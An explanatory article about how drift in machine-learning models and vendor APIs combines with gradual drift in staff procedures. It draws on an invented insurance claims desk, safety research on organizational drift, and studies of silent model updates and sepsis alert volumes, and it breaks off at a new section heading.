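# How machine-learning model drift and organizational drift interact

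## Two kinds of gradual change in a system that uses AI

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past examples how to turn an input, such as an insurance claim, into an output, such as a recommendation to pay. Organizations usually test a model before using it and write procedures for the people who will use and check it. Afterwards, both the model and the procedures can change. Model drift is a change in the behavior or accuracy of a model in use, which happens because its inputs change, the right answers change, or the supplier alters it. Organizational drift is a gradual move away from the designed or approved way of working, mostly without anyone deciding on it. Engineers study model drift and safety researchers study organizational drift, and the two groups have little contact.

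In an invented example, the claims desk at an insurance company uses a model to score each incoming claim by how likely it is to be false or inflated. The company pays low-scoring claims at once and sends high-scoring ones to a clerk, who is instructed to open the photographs and the repair estimate before deciding. A supervisor rechecks one in twenty of the automatic payments. The company tested the model on the previous year's claims and set the supervisor's sample size to match the error rate it found.

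Eighteen months later, a hailstorm has filled the queue with roof claims, which were rare in the training examples. Repair prices have gone up, so an estimate that once looked padded is now ordinary. The supplier has replaced the model with a newer one under the same name. The staff have also changed how they work, and each of them could give a sensible reason. The clerks, who have a backlog, settle small claims from the summary screen without opening the photographs. The supervisor, who has found almost no errors for months, now rechecks one payment in fifty. A manager has raised the score at which a claim goes to a clerk, and a neighboring department has begun to use the scores for business policies, a use that nobody tested.

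### Three ways a model's behavior can change

X is what the model receives about a case (the amount, the type of damage, the age of the policy), and Y is the correct answer, here whether the claim is sound. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, meaning how often each kind of claim arrives. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is the relation between inputs and correct answers, here the share of claims with the same inputs that are sound.

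Data drift is a change in P(X), as when roof claims rise from a tenth of the queue to half after the hailstorm. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, a €4,000 estimate for a bumper used to suggest padding but is now the going price. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on monitoring, uses the same notation. It calls data drift "feature drift" and adds prediction drift, a change in the distribution of the model's outputs, which a company can observe without knowing any of the correct answers.

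A short formula shows why data drift and concept drift do different things to accuracy. If f(x) is the model's output for an input x, its error rate e is

e = Σₓ P(x) · P(Y ≠ f(x) | x)

The overall error rate, e, is the share of each kind of case multiplied by the model's error rate on that kind, added up over all kinds. If the model errs on 2% of car claims and 10% of roof claims, and there are nine car claims for every roof claim, e is 2.8%. If the storm brings the mix to half and half, e rises to 6%, though the model has become no worse at either kind. If roof claims disappear, e falls to 2%. Data drift can therefore raise e, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how well the model handles the cases that become more common. If the mix stays at nine to one but concept drift raises the error rate on car claims from 2% to 8%, e rises from 2.8% to 8.2%.

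Real events often cause both feature drift and concept drift. Rising repair prices change what a €4,000 estimate means, but they also raise the amounts on the claims, so P(X) changes too. A ring of garages that learns to write false estimates in the style of honest ones is closer to pure concept drift, and it is much harder to notice. Leest and colleagues note that feature and prediction drift may be benign, while concept drift usually lowers performance and is difficult to detect because the change is in a variable that nobody observes at the time. The claims desk learns Y only by investigating, perhaps months later, and nobody ever investigates most automatic payments.

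Even a clear shift in the inputs can be hard to interpret. Leest and colleagues describe a website with a model that predicts which customers are about to leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, triggering an alert that would be the same for any of three causes. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or somebody may have changed the log format and corrupted the data, which calls for a repair.

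The formula also contains f, the model itself, which can change while P(X) and P(Y|X) stay the same. This happens when a vendor updates the model, or the software around it, while the customer keeps using it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which deals with fairness audits of language models that run on a provider's servers, divides such changes into version drift and product drift. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model under the same name but changes how it delivers it. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model, or redirects requests to another one. After either kind of change, an earlier audit no longer describes the model in use, and nothing in the audit's result shows that it is out of date.

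Calling a vendor update "drift" is a slight stretch, because someone at the supplier decides on it and it takes effect on a particular day. The distinction matters less to the customer. The claims staff didn't decide on the update, and some suppliers make silent updates, which change the model's behavior without any public notice tied to a version and a date. To the staff, a series of small updates over a year can then look like gradual change in the model.

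### Four accounts of organizational drift

Safety researchers began studying organizational drift because of accidents, mostly ones in which nobody seemed to have done anything outrageous. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described work as movement within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe operation. People constantly try small variations in how they do a job, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push for efficiency to avoid financial failure, while staff look for the way that takes the least effort. Together, these pressures give the random motion a direction, and the work migrates toward the safety boundary.

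Redundant defenses can hide this movement. A breach of one has no immediate visible effect, so the defenses tend to decay unnoticed. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for cargo, passengers, scheduling and docking had each been saving time or money in their own department, and none of them could see how much the ship's safety depended on the others' work. On the claims desk, a clerk who skips the photographs may be counting on the supervisor's sample without knowing that the supervisor has cut it.

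The sociologist Diane Vaughan was more interested in how people judge risk. She studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 despite a known problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Her *NASA Revisited* (2006) describes the normalization of deviance as the process by which NASA accepted one O-ring anomaly, then more and more of them, until flying with damaged seals was routine. The evidence that reached the engineers made this easy. According to *System Effects*, also by Vaughan, a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. When damage recurred often enough, engineers came to see it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Vaughan found the same pattern behind the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, this time with foam debris that had struck the shuttle on earlier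 flights.

Vaughan had not expected to find this. The official report had made her think of "amoral, calculating managers", she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but the archives showed an agency consistently following its own decision procedures. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies her concept to companies that build AI and also stresses that the process can happen without villains. Because it works through an organization's structure and culture, a search for the person who knowingly took the risk may find nobody.

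In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* explains the shootdown partly by practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Units adapt the common rules to their own work, and the adaptations do no harm until the units have to rely on each other. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, gives an ordinary example of such an adaptation. Standing orders required fighters to sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters flew to one town inside the zone so often that they had an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The paper also points to the "asynchronous evolution" of Army and Air Force equipment, which had left the two services with largely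 incompatible radios.

Sidney Dekker, a researcher in aviation human factors, describes drift into failure as a slow movement of operations toward the edge of what is safe, in small steps that each make sense to the people who take them. His paper *Why we need new accident models* traces one maintenance task on the type of airliner that crashed as Alaska Airlines flight 261 in 2000, after the screw that moves its tailplane failed. The manufacturer first recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours. It rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994, and in 1996 became eight months, which at Alaska meant about 2,550 hours. No single step after 1985 lengthened the interval by more than about 60%, but the final interval was more than seven times the original one. The interval between checks for wear grew in the same way, with the regulator's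 agreement.

Dekker attributes organizational drift to an imbalance in feedback. An airline can immediately measure what it saves by servicing a part less often, but it can't see the loss of safety as long as no plane crashes. His later book, *Drift into Failure*, develops this idea with complexity theory and argues that an organization's failures come from the same web of relationships as its successes.

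The four described different kinds of drift, though people often cite them together as if they had described one. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* separates three of them by their main image: a boundary for Rasmussen, a gap for Snook, and a descent that almost nobody sees for Dekker. Vaughan's image would be a standard that slides. These differences affect how drift can be detected. An inspector who compares the manual with the work can find Snook's gap, but would largely miss the longer greasing intervals at Alaska, because the airline had rewritten the manual at every step. The inspector would also miss much of what Vaughan describes, since NASA's staff believed they had followed every rule. Real cases mix the types. The screw from flight 261 also showed no sign of adequate grease from its last scheduled service, so at Alaska there was a gap between paper and practice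 too. Rasmussen's account is more helpful for deciding where to look, which is wherever pressure from cost and workload is greatest.

All four drew mainly on disasters. Disasters show how drift can end badly, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because an organization that drifted for twenty years without an accident is rarely investigated.

### Drift that keeps the work going

People also get most work done by departing from the written procedure. Rasmussen writes that rules are "never followed to the letter", because whoever writes an instruction has one task in mind, while the worker has several at once. He points out that civil servants can strike just by following the rules. Even in nuclear power plants, operators repeatedly modify their instructions, and their violations look quite rational given the workload and the time available.

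Research in health care is similarly mixed. In *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, community pharmacy staff described routine violations that they thought unlikely to harm anyone and often better than the official way of working. They also had some weaker reasons. Going along with colleagues was easier, and locum pharmacists, who move between shops, found it simpler to ask how things were done than to read each company's procedures. The judgments of risk are the staff's own, and Vaughan found that people at NASA also believed nothing would go wrong. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a literature review, found that only 17 of its studies, fewer than 30%, defined "workaround". Some of those definitions mentioned benefits to patients or greater efficiency, others mentioned unsafe behavior, and two suggested both.

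The effect of organizational drift, like that of data drift, still has to be established. If clerks stop opening photographs of cracked windscreens because the photographs never alter the decision, they may gain time for the roof claims that need it. But they are probably letting errors through if the photographs they skip are of roofs. A reviewer could not tell these cases apart from a log of skipped photographs unless the log also recorded the type of claim.

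### Four combinations

The model and the procedures can each stay the same or change, so a system that uses AI is in one of four conditions at any time.

| | Model stable | Model changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedures stable** | The desk works as the company approved it. The test results and the written checks both still describe it. | The clerks make the same checks as before, but on different errors: new kinds of claim, new prices or a replaced model. |
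| **Procedures changing** | The model makes the same errors as before, but clerks open fewer files, the sample shrinks, or another department starts using the scores. | Combined drift: the errors and the checks both differ from the ones the company approved. |

"Stable" here means close to the condition that the organization tested and approved, so whether a system counts as stable depends on the period considered. Nearly every claims desk belongs in the top left cell over a week, but few will over two years if prices move, suppliers release new models and staff come and go. A system can move from one cell to another overnight, when a supplier replaces a model, or so slowly that nobody could say which month it happened.

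If the insurer finds that it is paying more false claims than before, the model may be missing more of them, the clerks may be catching fewer, or both. Outcomes alone do not show which. To find out, the company needs a current error rate for the model and a current record of what the clerks do with its output. The model's scores contain no information about the clerks' work, and relying only on clerks who have stopped opening files gives an incomplete account of the model's errors.

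### Two fields that use the same word

Machine-learning engineers have good methods for studying model drift, and safety researchers have good methods for studying organizational drift. The engineers work with a running model's inputs, outputs and, where available, the correct answers, often in enormous quantities. They compare this month's distribution with last month's and set thresholds for alerts, which an on-call engineer handles. After reviewing 94 studies, Leest and colleagues judged research on monitoring "largely model-centric" and urged engineers to bring in information about the data pipelines, outside events and downstream applications around a model.

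Safety researchers work from accident reports, interviews, maintenance records and long observation of people at work. A single case can take years to study, and the result explains how work practices changed but provides few numbers to track on a dashboard. The researchers' counterparts inside a company are safety officers, auditors and operations managers, who may never see the model's logs.

The division is older than machine learning. Rasmussen complained in 1997 that each level of a hazardous system had its own discipline: engineers studied the equipment, psychologists the operators, management researchers the company, and lawyers and political scientists the regulation. He also noticed that technology changes much faster than management, and management faster than legislation. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, give a reason why studying the parts separately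 is risky. Decisions made independently in different parts of an organization can combine to affect safety, and methods that look only at the events just before an accident miss the slow migration that made it possible.

The word "drift" adds to the difficulty because engineers use it for a change in a probability distribution, which a test can detect, while safety researchers use it for a change in what people do and regard as normal. If the claims manager reports that "the system has drifted", the engineers will probably test the inputs, find little change, and close the ticket, while the clerks continue to skip the photographs. Research on information systems (IS) defines drift more broadly, as "unexpected outcomes stemming from interactions between IS and humans", a definition that *Auditing a Moving Target* takes from Tarafdar and colleagues. That definition would cover the clerks and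 the model together, though the paper applies it to changes on the provider's side.

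## When the model changes and the procedures do not

The claims desk may let through more false claims than it did a year earlier even if its staff follow the written procedure exactly, because the company designed its checks for a particular model and a particular mix of claims. A hailstorm can change the mix, and a vendor update can change the model without the staff knowing.

### Where a vendor can change behavior

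A company that uses a large language model often rents it from a supplier. The company's software sends a request naming the model to the supplier's programming interface, or API, and receives text in return. Several components turn that request into text, and the supplier can change any of them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes into three layers: the model itself, the system around it, and the surface (a chatbot or an API) through which people use it.

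Changing the model itself means changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A supplier can train the model further, or quantize it by storing each weight at lower precision, with fewer digits, so that the model costs less to run. Either can alter the output. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it runs each model. Together AI and Groq both offered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but Groq did not disclose its precision, so a customer who moved from one to the other could not tell whether the two versions matched.

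The system around the model includes the system prompt, standing instructions that the supplier places ahead of every user's request. Adding a sentence to it can affect every answer without changing the model's weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the social network X ran Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's makers blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

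Suppliers also run safety filters, separate programs that block some requests or answers. Microsoft's Azure service turns on a content filter by default for the OpenAI models it hosts, but OpenAI's own API does not. The same request to the same model can therefore be blocked on one service and answered on the other. When a supplier tightens a filter, it blocks some requests that used to get answers, even though the model has not changed.

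Routing determines which machine or model variant handles a request. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on faults that degraded its Claude Sonnet 4 model in August 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. Anthropic had not decided to make this change, and customers were still sending the same requests to the same model name.

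Finally, the name may be an alias, which the supplier can redirect to a newer model. A pinned version is a dated identifier that should always return the same model. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat stayed in service for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. Google's documentation describes its aliases as always pointing to the latest stable model. A customer who builds on an alias has accepted future updates on the supplier's schedule, even if no one there realized it.

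### What suppliers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard (August 2026) measures how much of this an outsider can find out. It scores nine suppliers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions, using their public documents, terms of service and standard APIs. The mean score was 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum, and totals ranged from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

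The separate answers are more useful to a customer than the totals. All nine suppliers put a version or date in their model names, but only five document a pinned version, and only two publish which version each alias currently points to. Eight keep a public changelog, mostly covering new models and prices. Only three or four suppliers (the paper gives both figures) use their changelogs to describe changes in the behavior of existing models. None of the seven suppliers that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

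None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one the supplier evaluated for safety. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic comes closest by naming the fixed version it tested. But a customer still has to trust the company that the API serves that version with the same prompt and filters.

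Seven of the nine suppliers publish numerical safety results, so a lack of testing doesn't explain the gap. Closing it also seems technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files, and a customer who has recorded the hash can later confirm that the files are identical. Customers could try to run their own comparisons, but six of the nine suppliers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. An insurer that approved a model partly because of its safety report is in the same position as an auditor whose fairness audit has expired without notice.

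One person scored all nine suppliers. The co-author audited the evidence but did not rescore them independently, so a few points either way may reflect one person's judgment. The scorecard also covers only what suppliers make public, so a supplier with careful internal controls but little public documentation would score badly. A supplier that makes frequent changes could still score well.

### Detecting changes from outside

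Chauvin and colleagues measured the changes themselves. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. Further training or quantization usually changes all the weights, so it tends to shift these probabilities even for a meaningless prompt. The researchers therefore sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities.

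The difficulty is that the numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed. A supplier processes many customers' requests together on many chips, and both the other requests and the choice of chip slightly affect the arithmetic. The test therefore compares averages from two periods. If ā₁(i) and ā₂(i) are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later period, and n is the number of different tokens observed, the test statistic is

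S = (1/n) · Σᵢ |ā₁(i) − ā₂(i)|

To find out how large S would be by chance, the researchers pool the responses from both periods, split them at random into two groups many times, and recalculate S for each split. If the real S is larger than nearly all the random ones, the model has probably changed. On models the researchers had altered themselves, the method could detect as little as one step of further training. They estimated that checking one model hourly would cost $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

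They then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. They compared each run of 24 responses with the next 24. Because they could not know when a real change had happened, they used a strict rule, flagging a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers. The observation time across all endpoints adds up to 42.8 years, which gives 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

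The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years. One of the OpenAI endpoints was a pinned version of GPT-4o, which showed no change from June to December 2025, so pinning seems to have worked there. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Publishing the files doesn't guarantee a stable endpoint, because the host can still change how it runs the model.

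The 0.86 figure includes all detected changes, harmful or not. The test doesn't identify the cause of a change or show whether it made the answers worse. New weights, a new system prompt and new chips can all trigger it, and in one case at the host Chutes, the researchers suspected a superficial change in how the service split text into tokens. Two of the 37 changes also appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model. But the strict rule will have missed small changes. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer.

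The method also works only where an API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a widely used gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them. For the rest, customers have to compare the text itself, which is slower and more expensive.

### When the format changes

The best-known measurement of a vendor update is now more than three years old. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In one test, they gave both versions 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, with an instruction to return only code. They submitted the responses unedited to the site's automatic judge, which accepted 52% of the March answers and 10% of the June answers.

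Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in the model's behavior and offered no evidence of a loss of capability. Many readers had taken the result as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. The June version had begun to put extra text around its code, including the triple quotation marks that make a chat window display a passage as code, and the judge could not run answers that contained them. Chen and colleagues removed the extra text in a later version of their paper and found that the share of accepted answers had risen from 52% in March to 70% in June. GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but its unedited output had become almost useless to a program that expected pure code.

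The dispute over another test ended less clearly. Chen and colleagues had asked whether given numbers were prime and found that accuracy fell steeply, but Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that every number in the original test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could do the task. Chen and colleagues later repeated their test with half primes and half composites, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. However, their composites were a random sample, so many would have had an obvious factor such as 2 or 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with any factor below 30. The easier composites may explain why the March version did well in one test and badly in the other.

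Chen and colleagues got the 52% and 10% by comparing two dated versions that OpenAI offered separately, although papers sometimes cite the figures as a change within a single version, as Chishti and colleagues do. The result shows what a customer could expect on moving from one version to the next. A customer who had pinned the March version would have been unaffected until OpenAI withdrew it, but at the time OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months.

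The objection about formatting is a good reply to the claim that GPT-4 was getting worse, but it is less reassuring to a company whose software reads the output, because software usually applies a literal rule. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, the model was told to answer yes or no in square brackets. The March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, mostly because it now wrote "[Yes]" with a capital letter. A person would hardly notice the change, but a program looking for "[yes]" would reject almost every answer.

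The same update could also repair a procedure, so whether it was an improvement depended on what the customer had built around the model. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, and asked it questions that required several searches. LangChain returned an error unless each reply was in a set format. The March version often didn't follow the format, so the application reported a failure even when the model had found the right answer, and only 1.2% of the final answers matched the correct ones, compared with 37.8% in June.

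A model change that crashes the software is easier to notice than one that the software mishandles without stopping. Suppose the model at the claims desk has always returned its score in the form 0.82 and, after an update, returns "82%". If the company's software stops with an error, somebody will fix it that morning. But a programmer may have set the software to treat any unreadable score as zero, so that a brief fault would not hold up the queue. The software would then pay every claim automatically, as programmed.

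In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, a developer named Misra similarly says that GPT's behavior changes without notice and "your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving". Newer models haven't removed the problem. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven of Anthropic's Claude models and found that results varied more between models on tasks requiring structured output than on database and login code. One database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The researchers ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand, so the failure could be ordinary random variation.

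Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, reports that technology managers looking ahead to 2027 advise companies to retest when their models change. To do that, a company has to know when its model has changed, and the scorecard suggests that suppliers often leave customers to find this out for themselves.

### What users know about the model's errors

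A change in which cases the model gets wrong is harder to see than a format change, which can stop a program at once, and an accuracy figure can hide most of it. On a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell 4.5 points between March and June 2023, from 86.6% to 82.1%, but 12.2% of its answers had changed. If a is the percentage of questions that went from right to wrong, and b the percentage that went from wrong to right, then a − b = 4.5 and a + b is at most 12.2, so a is between 4.5 and about 8.4. The June version may have newly failed as many as one question in twelve while correcting others. Some of the changes will be random, since these models don't always give the same answer to the same question.

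People who work with a model learn where it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. The model is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts the predictions for elderly patients and checks the others, as she learned to do with the old model.

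To test whether this happens, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game. In each round, a worker saw an object, such as a blue square, and a recommendation from an AI assistant, Marvin, about whether the object was defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would earn nothing on average. The only way to make money was to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

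The game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players the update was compatible, meaning Marvin made no new kinds of error and now failed only on, for example, small blue squares. For others, Marvin now failed on different objects. Players earned more after a compatible update, but after an incompatible one they did worse than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its errors again.

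The payoffs show how a team can perform worse after its assistant improves. The table gives the expected earnings over 100 objects for a player who knows Marvin's original errors perfectly, assuming an incompatible update moves all of them. These figures are calculated from the rules of the game, and the players' actual results were less clear-cut.

| | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Computed | Earnings |
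|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 0 | 20 | $3.20 |
| After a compatible update, same habits | 80 | 0 | 20 | $3.20 |
| After an incompatible update, same habits | 65 | 15 | 20 | $0.20 |
| After either update, new errors fully learned | 85 | 0 | 15 | $3.40 |

This player can gain at most 20 cents per 100 objects from the update. If the update is incompatible, the player loses $3.00 per 100 until they adapt. If adapting took 20 objects, the player would lose 60 cents and need about 300 more objects to earn it back, four times as many as the game had left.

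Bansal and colleagues then tested whether ordinary retraining moves errors in this way. They defined a compatibility score as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. GPT-4 would score between about 0.90 and 0.95 on the medical questions. Their simulations trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 for models predicting reoffending, credit risk and death in hospital. At 0.40, the new model gets 60% of the cases that the old one got right wrong, even though it is better overall. Replacing a model trained on 200 examples is an extreme case, so most real updates probably cause fewer of these new errors.

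A developer can raise the compatibility score by penalizing new errors during training, though this lowers accuracy somewhat. An update that suits most users may still be bad for a few. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, describe a hypothetical model for judging skin moles whose accuracy rises from 70% to 90% overall but falls to 60% on facial moles, one doctor's specialty. They adjusted the training to individual users and improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility by about 20% on average, though some users gained nothing. A supplier with thousands of business customers is unlikely to do this for each of them.

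The game is simpler than any real job. The players had no expertise, the penalty for a mistake was four times the reward for a success, and they learned after every round whether they had been right. Because of this immediate feedback, the game probably overstates how quickly people recover. Clerks at the claims desk may not learn the truth about a claim for months, if ever, so they would relearn much more slowly. No direct replication seems to have appeared.

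*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) reports a related experiment on whether people notice a model update at all. In it, 252 people used face recognition to help identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, and the software randomly used either a 2017 model or a much better 2021 model. The older model returned an average of 378 possible matches, compared with only 20 for the newer one. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

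Participants were right 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change slightly more often in searches where the model had not changed (62%) than in those where it had (57%). They were new to the task and saw a different photograph nearly every time, so a clerk with years of experience of similar claims might do better. But the participants had been asked to look for a change, which clerks are not asked to do.

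*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a model after an update had reduced its performance. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that the weeks after an update to a medical model are themselves a safety risk, because doctors still rely on what they knew about the old version. He uses the term "update opacity" for a user's inability to understand how or why an update changed a model's behavior. He also notes that two hospitals may update their copies of the same model separately. A doctor who works at both could then enter the same symptoms and get two different diagnoses, and the one from the more recently updated copy would not necessarily be correct.

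### Thresholds and staffing

Procedures also contain numbers. An organization chooses a threshold, the score above which a case goes to a person, and then hires enough people to deal with those cases. If N is the number of cases a day and t the threshold, the daily number of alerts is

alerts = N · P(f(X) ≥ t)

The staff can control t, but the probability also depends on the inputs and the model. Data drift can change the workload without making the model less accurate, and so can a vendor update that slightly raises all the scores.

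This happened suddenly at American hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Many used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) applied a fixed threshold score of 6 at all the hospitals and counted at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

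| Weeks from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| +2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| +3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| +5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. If only patients without alerts had left and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen to 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 more alerts a day. A nurse looking after the same number of patients as before would have received more than twice as many alerts.

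Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study doesn't show that the model had become less accurate. The remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been justified, but the nurses' workload would have gone up either way.

For a given mix of patients, the threshold also determines how many alerts are false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports on another model, used where 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without, which works out to about six false alerts for every true one. If sepsis became half as common and those two rates stayed the same, there would be about twelve. Staff who had learned to expect one real case in seven alerts would find one in thirteen, though neither the model nor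 the threshold had changed.

The procedures that staff follow after an alert may also stop suiting their patients. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals built many of their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could lead staff to follow a routine unsuited to a patient with COVID-19.

At the University of Michigan, nurses complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The drift was easy to notice because it gave the nurses more work. If the drift had lowered the scores instead, so that sick patients no longer reached the threshold, the nurses would have had fewer interruptions and no reason to complain.

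## When the procedures change and the model does not

Suppose instead that the insurer's model has not changed. The company uses a pinned version, the mix of claims is steady, and a monthly test on a fixed set of old claims still shows 96% accuracy, the same as at launch. The insurer could still be paying more false claims, because the test measures only the model's answers to those old claims. The insurer's risk also depends on which claims the staff send to the model, what they do with the scores, how many errors they correct and how well they can judge a claim without the model.

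Out of 10,000 claims, the model gets 400 wrong. If the clerks and the supervisor correct 300 of those, 100 errors get through. If they start to rush and correct only 200, the number that get through doubles to 200. The catch rate, the share of the model's errors that people correct, has fallen from 75% to 50%, but the monthly test still shows 96% accuracy.

### Untested cases and local settings

The department that borrowed the scores for business policies has created another gap of this kind, because the monthly test contains only private claims and doesn't measure errors on business ones. If the model errs on 4% of private claims and 12% of business claims, and business claims come to make up a quarter of the total, the true error rate is 6%. P(X) has changed because colleagues sent the model different work, rather than because of a hailstorm.

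Clinics also extend the use of their tools, often for good reasons. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the colon, growths that can turn into cancer, and detection software can mark likely polyps on the screen. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after they used such software. Of the 5,013 examinations, 664 were of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, and the software was available in 250 of those. Abnormal tissue can look different in these patients, and the researchers warn that the software's training images may not cover those differences. Other studies exclude such patients, but the Norwegian trial included them because doctors see them in ordinary practice. For the same reason, a clinic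 that buys the software will probably use it on them.

The doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 15% of these patients when working without the software, compared with 28% of patients examined because of symptoms. A low detection rate in this group is therefore normal and would not by itself indicate a weakness in the software.

Staff also change settings. The Norwegian doctors had been advised to switch the software on when they began to withdraw the camera, but two of the 13 kept it on for the whole examination. This may have been harmless, though longer use allows more false markings, which can tire doctors. The researchers knew about the change because the two doctors told them, but an ordinary clinic might never ask its staff how they use the software.

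On the claims desk, the manager made a bigger change by raising the score at which a claim goes to a clerk. Suppose the threshold moves from 0.6 to 0.7, and on an average day 80 claims score between the two, ten of them false. Clerks used to examine these claims. Now the company pays all 80 automatically, including the ten false ones. Engineers often summarize a model's quality by the probability that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. That probability doesn't depend on the threshold, so it stays the same after the change.

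Staff can do the same with a language model by editing its prompt. A clerk who finds the model's summaries too long might add an instruction to mention only serious discrepancies. The summaries then leave out small discrepancies, and the company's test results are from the earlier prompt, which nobody uses now.

### Reviewers who approve more

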